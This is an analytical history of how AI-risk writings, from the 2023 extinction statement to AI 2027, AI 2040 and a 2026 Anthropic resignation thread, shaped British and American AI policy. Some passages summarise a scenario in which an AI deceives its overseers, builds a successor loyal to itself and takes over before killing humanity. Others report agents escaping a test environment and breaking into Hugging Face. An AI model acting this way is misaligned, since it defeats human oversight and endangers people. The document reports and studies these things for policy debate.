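On 24 May Rishi Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their joint statement, the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), says they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The same words appear in LBC's *Sunak and AI leaders discuss 'existential threats' and disinformation fears* (2023), a news report time-stamped 21:54 that evening, so they were not added to the government web page later.

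The one-sentence statement on extinction appeared on 30 May. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the signatories, along with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

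Downing Street had spoken of existential threats six days before the statement came out, so the published statement cannot have first led Sunak's government to acknowledge them.

Sunak may still have heard about the Center for AI Safety's statement before it was published on 30 May. The center had to collect signatures before then, and all three chief executives who met Sunak on 24 May signed. One of them may have mentioned the statement at the meeting, or an official may have seen a draft. In either case, Sunak would have learned of it through people with access to Downing Street, not through the publicity that made it famous. The simplest reading is that the three men gave much the same warning twice, first to Sunak in private and then to the public.

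Sunak shared the statement on Twitter the day it was published and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". He also told broadcasters that he had met the companies' leaders the week before and wanted people to feel reassured, STV News reported. The next day, Hayward (2023) still described the government as "keenly light touch" in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*.

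On 7 June, eight days after the statement, Sunak announced the summit. The UK Government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), refers to the experts who had warned "last week" that AI could endanger humanity. This is the best evidence that the statement contributed to a decision, but it is not very strong. The release coincided with a trip to see President Biden and carried supportive quotations from Hassabis, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and executives at Palantir and Microsoft, which is a lot to arrange in eight days. The joint statement of 24 May had already called Britain "well placed to lead the international discussion". Officials may well have been planning a summit before 30 May, in which case they used the experts' warning to open an announcement they would have made anyway.

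The statement's most prominent official use came on 26 October, a week before the summit, when Sunak read it out in full in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023). He said he took it seriously because "so many of the biggest developers of this technology" were themselves warning of the danger. The statement is 22 words long and contains no argument, so any authority it had came from its signatories.

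He qualified the quotation by saying that losing control of AI belonged to "the most unlikely but extreme cases", that some experts thought it would never happen, and that nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet. He said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", which was roughly the White Paper's position in March. But the government now intended to test the companies' models itself, through a new AI Safety Institute.

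### Why Britain acted

ChatGPT is the obvious rival explanation for the policy, and it probably contributed to the texts as well. Without it, far fewer newspapers would have printed the warnings. But people in many countries were using ChatGPT, and only Britain called a global summit on AI safety. ChatGPT had also been public for four months when the White Paper appeared, so its release alone cannot explain why the government's tone changed between the end of March and 24 May.

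Britain's wish for a diplomatic role explains the summit better than any text does. The announcement of 7 June said that leaving the European Union allowed the country to act more quickly, and ranked its AI sector third in the world, behind the United States and China. Ada Derana's *UK to host world's first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) described Sunak as struggling to show that Britain still mattered after Brexit. A few days later he offered the country as a home for a global regulator, according to Alliance News' *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation* (2023). A summit also suited a government that did not want to legislate, because it could lead the world's discussion without imposing new duties on British companies.

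Ambition does not explain why Sunak chose catastrophic risk as the subject, since he could have sought the same prestige with a summit on AI in medicine. Somebody had to persuade him that it was a respectable topic for heads of government, and the best-documented candidates are the company leaders, who met him on 24 May. The technology secretary, Chloe Smith, also invited senior AI figures to Downing Street, where she asked how Britain could lead in tackling the risks, according to the UK Government's *Technology Secretary holds roundtable with leading AI innovators*. The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation* describes Hassabis as a government adviser as well as a signatory of the extinction statement. It also reports that when Sunak was asked at an event in June whether he believed there was an existential risk, he talked first about jobs and misuse, then about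 dangers that "some would call existential".

Other advisers may have reached these views long before 2023, some with support from donors who fund AI safety work, and the company leaders certainly had. Hogarth's essay quotes Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, calling AI the "number one risk for this century" in 2011. If older books and papers helped persuade Legg and his colleagues, and they persuaded Sunak, then those older works may have done the most to bring about the summit, and an account that starts in 2023 would miss them.

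Pressure from voters seems a less likely explanation. Polls that year found people uneasy about AI, but Sunak discussed existential threats with the companies before he tried to reassure the public. Haas's theory of expert networks predicts that order, but the theory that news coverage sets the political agenda does not. The dates best fit the explanation that company leaders persuaded Sunak, who was already looking for an international role, at a time when ChatGPT had made the subject urgent, and he could then quote the extinction statement.

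### Extinction and present harms at Bletchley

Many researchers objected to this emphasis from the beginning. The Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, responded to the pause letter with a statement that Hogarth summarises in his essay. The institute dismissed existentially dangerous AI as "hype" that companies use to attract attention and capital, and wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. When the extinction statement came out, the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) carried a headline asking whether the statement was a marketing ploy. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, replied to the charge of distraction that regulators could deal with "urgent, ongoing harms" as well, and Hogarth held the same view.

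The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023). The declaration does not contain the words "extinction" or "existential". Its strongest passage warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", from the most capable models. The preceding paragraph calls issues such as fairness, bias, privacy and human rights "critically important".

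The declaration gives present harms more attention in its wording than in its promises. Its closing agenda covers shared research on the risks of "frontier" AI (the most capable general-purpose models) and national policies to deal with them. On bias and privacy, the signatories welcome work that other bodies are doing. The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) shows the same imbalance. It reports that participants wanted current harms tackled with "the same energy" as frontier risks, but the main results it lists are a scientific report on frontier AI, the new institute, and a plan for governments to test models before release. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the European Union, but not China, as parties to that plan.

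People who feared extinction were disappointed as well. *On the UK Summit*, a blog post, judged the event a success overall but complained that the declaration "neglected existential risk". Perrigo (2023) noted in *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit* that the companies' promise of early access came with few details. Quartz reported that Britain, unlike the United States and the European Union, had no plans for specific legislation on AI.

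Talk of extinction crowded out present harms only if governments would otherwise have done more about them. The European Union kept negotiating its AI Act throughout 2023, and the Council of Europe continued work on its treaty on AI and human rights, so the summit did not halt work elsewhere. Later experiments found no sign that reading about extinction makes people less concerned about present harms. That doesn't settle the question for governments, because the agenda of a two-day summit and the staff of a new institute are limited. In Britain, at least, most of the new money and expertise went to frontier risks.

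### The institutions since 2023

The summits have continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, but without "safety" in the title. At Bletchley, the countries commissioned a scientific report, led by Bengio, which became the *International AI Safety Report*.

Hogarth's taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. Sunak had said that it would examine everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. In February 2025 a Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The change came in the same week that Britain and the United States declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration, and Fortune (2025) interpreted the revised mission as part of an effort to fall into line with President Trump. The institute did drop some present harms, but only fifteen months after Bletchley and apparently for the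 sake of security and relations with Washington.

The institute has lasted, as Downs expected of bodies that governments create at the height of public concern. According to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, it was the only organisation outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to assess the safety of Claude Mythos, a model the company had considered too dangerous to release. Within a week the institute published its evaluation, in which it warned that Mythos could break into previously secure critical infrastructure.

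## Situational Awareness and AI 2027 in Washington

Campaigners and critics in Washington point more often to two long texts than to the one-sentence statement that Sunak read out in October 2023. The two texts are Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, from June 2024, and the scenario *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues released in April 2025. Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo had both left OpenAI in April 2024, and both thought AGI could arrive by about 2027, but they wanted nearly opposite things from the US government. Aschenbrenner wanted it to reach superintelligence before China did, while Kokotajlo feared where such a race would lead.

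### The argument of the essay

Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which studied how to control superintelligence. OpenAI fired him for leaking information. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, relates his account that he had only asked outside experts to comment on a safety document. He also told an interviewer that the real cause was a memo in which he called the company's defences against foreign spies inadequate. OpenAI denied this, according to a profile in Fortune. He published the essay himself on 4 June and promoted it in a four-hour podcast interview.

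"Situational Awareness" starts with trends in computing. It estimates that the computing power behind the leading models grows by a factor of roughly 3.2 a year, or half an order of magnitude, and that better algorithms contribute about the same again. Together, the two trends multiply "effective" computing power by about ten each year, and by about 10,000 over four years. The essay also counts gains from "unhobbling", which means removing limits on a model, for example by turning a chatbot into an agent that can carry out long tasks alone.

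Aschenbrenner then relates growth in computing power to gains in ability. He writes that GPT-2 performed roughly like a preschooler and GPT-4, four years later, like a smart high-school student. Another jump of that size would make AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Companies could then run hundreds of millions of copies of the system as AI researchers, which could complete a decade of progress in algorithms in a year or less. At half an order of magnitude a year, a decade's progress is a factor of 100,000. Superintelligence would follow soon afterwards.

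In the rest of the essay, Aschenbrenner expected companies to build ever larger data centres, eventually at a cost of a trillion dollars. He thought the AI labs guarded their secrets so badly that China could steal them. He also thought nobody yet knew how to control a superintelligence, although researchers could probably find a way. He argued that the democracies had to build superintelligence first because it would give its owner a decisive military advantage. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would recognise this and start its own programme, which he called "The Project" and compared to the building of the atomic bomb.

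The weakest part of the argument in *Situational Awareness* is its comparison of AI models with schoolchildren. Anyone can check the growth in computing power, but no agreed scale measures a model's progress from preschooler to student, so the trend in ability is partly an analogy. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argued that the forecast rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) raised a similar concern about the essay's "speculation and projection", but recommended it as a summary of what senior people in Silicon Valley were telling one another.

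The forecast also does not give enough support to the political conclusion. A reader could accept every number in the first two chapters and still decide that the United States should negotiate with China as soon as possible.

### Its readers in government

Ivanka Trump praised the essay on social media, but she held no government post, so this is evidence only that it had reached the Trump family. Fortune reports that policymakers and national security officials eagerly passed it around, but names none of them. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, told the magazine that he had expected "some general or national security person" to read it and demand action, which was a well-informed guess about future readers.

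Some officials may have read "Situational Awareness" without being named as readers, and others may have heard its argument from colleagues. An expert on AI governance told Fortune that Aschenbrenner had taken "common wisdom" from inside the labs and packaged it well, so an official could have picked up the same ideas from almost anyone who worked there.

### The call for a Manhattan Project

The best-known claim about the essay's influence concerns the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to advise it on China. The commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, published that November, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 members approved the report, which listed this proposal first among its ten most important recommendations.

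The commissioners asked that Congress let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and that the defence secretary give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the top priority in the system for filling defence orders. Dean Ball, an AI policy researcher, explained in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that the rating would put the government first in line for every chip Nvidia sells, though it would not allow officials to seize private property.

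Some people who worked on AI safety immediately blamed Aschenbrenner for the recommendation, and the dates are compatible with that. The commission's chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) draws on a hearing held in February 2024, four months before the essay, and its discussion of AI deals with chips, cloud computing, data and existing models. The report was current to 11 October, so someone may well have added the idea in the four months after the essay came out. Ball could find no mention of AGI or the Manhattan Project in the report outside the recommendation, which he thought read like an insertion. The recommendation also looks hurried, since Ball and The Washington Times (2024) both quoted a definition of AGI as systems that would "usurp" the sharpest human minds, where the commission's documents now say "surpass".

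Michael Kuiken, a commissioner and former Senate aide, told Axios (2025) that he had put the idea to his colleagues and warned them that China's progress could surprise the United States at any time. At a hearing he said that if China reached AGI first, the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage". Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Tong, a Reuters reporter, that the countries first to exploit rapid technological change can shift the balance of power. Neither man credited the essay in these remarks, but that is only slight evidence against its influence.

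The wording of the recommendation gives some reason to doubt that it was based on the essay. Aschenbrenner distinguishes AGI, which matches human experts, from the superintelligence he expects it to build. The commission combines the two by defining AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans that would also surpass the best human minds at every task. A drafter working from the essay would probably have kept them separate, and might also have included Aschenbrenner's most urgent practical demand, better security at the labs, which is missing from the recommendation. In both texts, the government would work through private companies, but Washington usually buys technology that way, as Kuiken pointed out when he cited the Apollo programme.

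Other people also used the Manhattan Project as a model for AI. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years before Aschenbrenner's essay brought the idea to a mainstream audience. The Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch 'Manhattan Projects' for Defense* (2024) reported in July that advisers close to Trump wanted a series of such projects for military technology. The draft order came six weeks after the essay, so it doesn't prove that the phrase was already in political use. But the advisers may have chosen the comparison independently, since they wanted weapons and less regulation, a different programme from Aschenbrenner's, and the atomic bomb is the first example many Americans think of when they want the government to build something fast.

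Congress had appointed the commissioners to examine the risks from China, so they did not need an essay to raise that concern. Aschenbrenner may have helped make AGI, rather than AI in general, the object of the race, but this is only plausible. A draft of the recommendation with a marginal note referring to him, or a commissioner's recollection of having read him, would be what Collier calls a smoking gun, but neither has come to light.

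If the essay was a source, the commissioners used only part of it. When Axios asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged "risks along the way" but said he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese. Aaronson had feared something similar, telling Fortune that people who wanted to accelerate at all costs would use the essay, even if Aschenbrenner did not agree with them.

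Ball's main complaint was that the report gave no reasons for such a large programme. He asked whether AGI was comparable to a bomb or more like electricity, which every modern army needs but nobody would acquire through a secret project. He also doubted that the United States would win a race run by governments, because China could build power stations and data centres faster. The commission can only advise, and in February 2025 its members were still promoting the proposal in Congress, which was busy with the budget.

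### The hedge fund

Aschenbrenner launched an investment fund alongside the essay and gave it the same name. The investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross backed it, as did Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe. The fund bought shares in companies that would gain from an AI boom, such as chip makers and electricity suppliers, and bet against industries that might fall behind. Fortune reported that the fund managed more than $1.5 billion by 2025 and gained 47 per cent after fees in the first half of that year.

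The fund grew far larger in 2026 and then nearly collapsed. According to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*, the fund's assets peaked at $45 billion, and it had reportedly returned 439 per cent in the first half of the year. It had bought many of its shares with borrowed money, so when AI shares fell in July, its banks demanded more collateral. It had to sell almost all its listed shares to Citadel, a larger hedge fund, just before the market recovered. Calcalist's *25-year-old AI investor's $16 billion bet hits a brutal reality check* says only that Citadel bought part of the portfolio.

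Fortune's own reporting supports the main facts. Roytburg (2026) wrote in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* on 31 July that the fund had "nearly" blown up. Two weeks later Fortune (2026) reported that the trading firm Jane Street had lost about $15 billion in July, its first losing month in roughly a decade, as the fund's troubles pushed down share prices. The $15 billion figure came from one unnamed person.

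The losses and the earlier profits are both poor evidence about whether the essay is right. A fund that borrows two dollars for every dollar of its own loses 60 per cent of its money when its shares fall by 20 per cent, and it may have to sell before any recovery. Some investors still took the profits seriously. When AI shares dropped in January 2025 after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model, a large technology fund reportedly kept its shares because an analyst said, "Leopold says it's fine."

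More seriously, critics object that Aschenbrenner would profit if governments took his advice. A national programme to build AGI would need huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, and his fund owned companies that sell both. One former OpenAI researcher told Fortune that many people agreed with Aschenbrenner's arguments but disapproved of him encouraging a race with China or raising money on excitement about AGI. Another thought that either he had stopped worrying about extinction or he was arguably being disingenuous.

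His friend Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the fund was a "theory of change", because investors listen to someone who stakes his own money on his predictions. This is a fair answer to anyone who doubts that Aschenbrenner believes what he writes about the pace of AI, but not to people who object to his advice on China. He could make money from a boom in data centres whether or not an American race to superintelligence was a good idea, so his investments don't show whether he thinks the race is safe. The conflict of interest was at least public, since Axios mentioned his investment firm less than three weeks after the essay appeared, but an official who received only the PDF from a colleague might not have known about it.

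### The story in AI 2027

Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI because he thought the company was putting products ahead of safety. He wrote *AI 2027* with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander helped turn their draft into a readable story. They released it as a free website on 3 April 2025, and *The New York Times* covered it the same day.

AI 2027 follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that trains AI systems mainly to speed up its own research. Early in 2027 Chinese spies steal one of these models, which convinces the White House that it is in a race. By spring OpenBrain is running thousands of copies of a system that writes code better than any human. By September it has one that is better than any human at AI research as a whole. The company's safety staff then find signs that this system is deceiving them and pursuing aims of its own. Someone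 leaks the evidence to the press, and a small committee of company executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using the system.

The story then splits into two endings. In one, the committee decides that China is too close behind to risk a delay. The system designs a successor loyal to itself, which wins the trust of the government and the public, takes over more and more of the economy and the armed forces, and kills humanity with biological weapons around 2030. In the other, the committee slows down. Researchers shut off the suspect system and build new ones whose reasoning they can read. The United States pools its companies' computing power, keeps its lead and reaches a settlement with China. Humanity survives, but a handful of people hold extraordinary power.

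AI 2027 says its authors wrote the scenario one short period at a time, asking each time what would probably happen next, and threw away several drafts. They combined trends in computing with comments from more than a hundred readers and the results of tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis. By their account, they did not aim for any particular ending. They wrote the disaster first, then added the other branch to show a more hopeful outcome from the same starting point.

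Kokotajlo and his colleagues thought their assumptions led to the disastrous ending of AI 2027. They had to look for the happier ending, and they did not offer it as a plan. Readers who treat the scenario as a choice between two policies, racing or slowing down, therefore take more advice from it than the writers intended.

Until *AI 2027* splits into two endings, it describes much the same future as *Situational Awareness*. AI takes over AI research, progress accelerates, China steals what it can and the government steps in. Aschenbrenner sees the rivalry with China as the reason to move fast, whereas in *AI 2027* it leads the committee to keep using a system that it has good grounds to distrust.

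### Vance's answer on a pause

The evidence that *AI 2027* reached a senior official is much better than the evidence for *Situational Awareness*, because the official said so himself. On 15 May 2025, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat published a conversation with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. Six days later, he published an interview with the vice-president, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (Douthat, 2025), in which Vance said he had read the paper by Douthat's earlier guest.

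Douthat asked whether the American government would be able to pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know. He said that if the United States paused and China carried on, Americans might end up under the power of Chinese AI.

People who follow AI policy disagreed about what Vance's response meant. Some thought it showed that AI 2027 was a remarkable success for a single piece of writing. In their view, Washington had spent a decade treating every new technology as a contest America must win against China, yet the vice president did not dismiss a pause in AI development out of hand and seemed to understand why someone might want one. Others took his response as a refusal, arguing that a pause will always lose if officials see it as the alternative to beating China, and that AI 2027 had not changed how Vance saw the choice.

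The hopeful reading gives the scenario slightly too much credit, since Douthat was the one who brought up a pause. But Vance could easily have said no. Three months earlier he had told the Paris AI summit that he was there to talk about opportunity, not safety. His objection in Rome was that China might not join a pause, which leaves room for one that China does join, provided somebody can check that it is complying.

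His other answers suggest that the scenario had not persuaded him. When Douthat asked how people would cope with feeling obsolete, Vance replied that new technology usually makes workers more productive, and said there were more bank tellers than before the cash machine. Matthew Yglesias pointed out in Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously* that the number of bank tellers had fallen by about half since 2007, though he gave Vance credit for engaging with the subject at all, which few politicians were doing. Vance also suggested that AI might let truck drivers get a little more sleep. Someone who expected the events of *AI 2027* would have had much larger concerns. Of the steps from exposure to decision, Vance had reached attention, but there is little sign that he had reached belief.

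The administration's policy did not move towards a pause. In January 2025, more than two months before the scenario came out, President Trump had ordered officials to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. The plan that followed in July was titled *Winning the Race*. *Trump Administration Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), a briefing by the law firm O'Melveny, counts about ninety recommendations in it, on faster innovation, more infrastructure and American leadership abroad. In December the White House was preparing an order to override state laws on AI. Axios' *MAGA scrambles to influence Trump's AI executive order* (2025) described conservatives trying to soften it, and several Republican governors had already objected that states needed a say in protecting children and jobs.

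Vance has sounded more wary since. In June, The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* (2026) found it unclear how his thinking might translate into policy. In September, Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) reported that he had used that phrase about certain uses of AI while talking to a Christian podcaster. The article contrasted the remark with the administration's enthusiasm for deregulation and data centres. Vance was answering a question about the end times, and his unease was partly about people treating AI as a person. His religious beliefs explain those remarks at least as well as a scenario he had read more than a year before.

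An official proposal that matched the requests of Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, would be more specific evidence of influence. The group's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* suggested a select committee of Congress on AGI and a national register of AI chips. It also called for the government to prepare equipment that would let data centres run existing models but not train new ones. A bill with all three would be difficult to explain without the group's influence.

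### When the dates moved

In December 2025 Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote that AI was moving towards fully automated research more slowly than their scenario had suggested. News reports presented this as a retreat. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had criticised the scenario from the start, had announced earlier, when Kokotajlo began giving later dates, that doomsday was postponed. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus wrote that the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was also angry and felt misled.

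AI 2027 never predicted AGI in 2027 in the way its title implies, according to its authors. When it was published, 2027 was roughly their most likely single year for AGI, but their median estimates, the dates by which they thought AGI had an even chance of arriving, were later. For example, suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20 per cent chance of arriving in 2027 and a 12 per cent chance in each of the next three years, with the rest spread over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative chance does not pass 50 per cent until 2030, and there is an 80 per cent chance that AGI does not arrive in 2027.

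They had said this in a note on the website, but they also chose the title, which far more people saw. An official who remembered only the title "AI 2027" had some reason to feel misled.

Marcus also called the scenario "a work of fiction, not a work of science" when it came out, and thought it had a very small chance of coming true as written, which is the conjunction argument again. He said such stories were "practically marketing materials" for OpenAI and Anthropic, because investors pay more for a company that seems close to AGI. He blamed popular podcasts, which he believed the White House listened to, for promoting the scenario while refusing to let him reply.

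His largest claim is that the United States has built its whole AI policy around the idea that AGI is near. If he means that *AI 2027* was responsible, the dates do not support him, because Trump's January order came first. His claim is more plausible if he means the general expectation of early AGI, which Aschenbrenner, the company leaders and many others had encouraged. Even so, officials who wanted cheap energy, new factories and a lead over China had reasons to support the same policy regardless of when AGI arrived.

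In April 2026 the authors reversed direction and became more confident in their forecast, writing that new AI programming tools had brought the pace of progress closer to their original scenario. This challenged anyone who had declared the forecast dead in December. Alexander later claimed in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the scenario had foreseen the rapid spread of coding agents early that year, though he helped write it and so is not a neutral judge.

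Forecasters should change their estimates when the evidence changes, but revised estimates can be hard to use in politics. An official who had cited the 2027 date in a meeting would have looked foolish in December and somewhat less foolish in April. The known damage is small. The public complaints came from a long-standing critic and from an adviser to a government that had already decided against slowing down, so neither shows that AI 2027 lost a supporter because of the revision. The revision did give opponents a simple way to dismiss AI 2027, and the later correction received much less notice.

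### AI 2040: Plan A

On 9 July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second scenario, *AI 2040*. The year in the title is part of its advice. It describes Plan A as "a recommendation, not a prediction", which removes the confusion over dates. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if governments had done nothing. Instead, the United States and China agree to hold it back until 2040, make the AI companies disclose much more about their work, and spread control of the technology across more firms and countries.

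It addresses the question Vance raised in Rome, since the delay depends on each country being confident that the other has stopped too. In a long interview with the *80,000 Hours* podcast, Kokotajlo discussed how the two governments might reach such an agreement. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) introduce the discussion as a proposal, not a forecast.

Semafor reported that supporters of faster AI development immediately attacked the plan, rejecting the premise that superintelligent AI would inevitably destroy humanity. Kokotajlo told Semafor that he and his co-authors were "not exactly de-growthers" and that people would enjoy the benefits of AI only if they avoided its dangers. Some readers who shared his fears wanted him to go further. They argued that a government willing to carry out Plan A might also be willing to dismantle the AI chip industry, which would leave fewer chips for anyone trying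 to cheat.

The Center for AI Safety covered the scenario in its newsletter, *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*. The day after publication, Tremlett (2026) opened a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI 2040*. The first person to reply had never understood who these scenarios were for and did not think politicians cared about them. Vance had read the previous scenario, but afterwards he asked what China would do, and Plan A requires a response from Beijing as well as Washington.

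## September 2026: a resignation post, an essay and Congress

In July 2026, the month *AI 2040* came out, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning on X that drew well over 100 million views, and within three days dozens of members of Congress were calling for action. Most news reports tied the calls to the post, but several of the measures members called for predated it, and at least one predated the break-in.

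### The summer before the post

*‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had got into real computer systems without permission. Both companies paused some of their tests. The attack on Hugging Face was the more alarming case because hundreds of agents worked together on it.

More than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, signed an open letter that July. According to Lichtenberg, they asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Sanger and Volz seem to describe the same letter in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, but they count more than 1,300 computer scientists as signatories. They call it a deliberate echo of Albert Einstein's letter to President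 Roosevelt. That is an odd model for a request to slow down, because Einstein's letter helped start the atomic bomb project.

By 14 September, members of Congress had already introduced dozens of AI bills, some to regulate the industry and some to help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had introduced the FRONTIER Act in June, according to a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill would make developers of the most capable models report incidents and accept independent audits, and it would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had a bill to make developers keep a "kill switch" for their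 systems.

Lieu and another Democrat, Bill Foster, had also met their party's House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, to discuss a select committee on AI. They met the week before Coxon's post, according to *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal report from the week of the post, carried by Hindustan Times.

These members were specialists. For many of their colleagues, Sanger and Volz found, AI had until then mattered mainly because voters disliked data centres.

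### Coxon's post and Hubinger's reply

Coxon was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, the last four months at Anthropic, and gave up his equity when he left, according to Solender (2026), *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*.

In a thread of seven short posts, Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is out. Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* reports most of the rest of the thread. Coxon thought that many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, and that people at Anthropic had, but felt compelled to race in case somebody less careful won. He was also more hopeful than the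 headlines suggested, writing that "warning shots" such as the Hugging Face attack had made pacing agreements between American companies more viable, though preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving models.

The thread is an insider's account of what the people who build AI believe, and it contains almost no argument about why AI would kill anyone. Outsiders could check the account only by asking other people who build AI.

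Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within hours that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet for keeping superintelligence under control. He put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), published at 07:33 GMT on 9 September, included his reply. Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also backed Coxon. Most people who saw Coxon's thread therefore saw it after current employees had confirmed it, and the thread's reach can't be separated from the reach of their replies. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* and Sanger and Volz both repeated Hubinger's figure but left out its condition about regulation and a slowdown.

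Axios reported over 110 million views of the post in that article and 142 million in *Behind the Curtain*, written about 36 hours after the post. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), put the total at 169 million by 13 September. Huamani wrote that the posts had reached more than 100 million people, which confuses views with people.

Other measures were smaller but required people to do more than scroll. Views of Wikipedia's article on existential risk from AI rose more than tenfold and set a record for the page, according to a second Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. Nate Soares's publisher told him that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, had sold more copies on 9 September than it usually sold in a week. The Wikipedia increase is more impressive, because a year-old book may not sell many copies in a usual week.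 Palisade Research, a safety non-profit funded mainly by grants, received several individual donations, including one for $40,000. But an executive coach who spoke to about a dozen chief executives in the San Francisco Bay Area that Thursday found that none of them took the danger seriously.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In a 3,800-word essay published on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that AI companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a network of hijacked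 computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

He proposed three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
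- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify them.

Amodei did not call for a halt in training. He also defended his refusal to support a pause in 2023, when he thought the extra time would have been useless. He wrote that studying the models of that period to learn how to control later ones would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models are capable enough to misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from.

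Coxon's thread may have made Amodei publish his essay sooner, but there is little sign that it gave him the idea. The essay came out four days after the post, and Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Both of his reasons, however, date from before the post, and he linked the phrase "pacing the frontier" to the employees' July letter.

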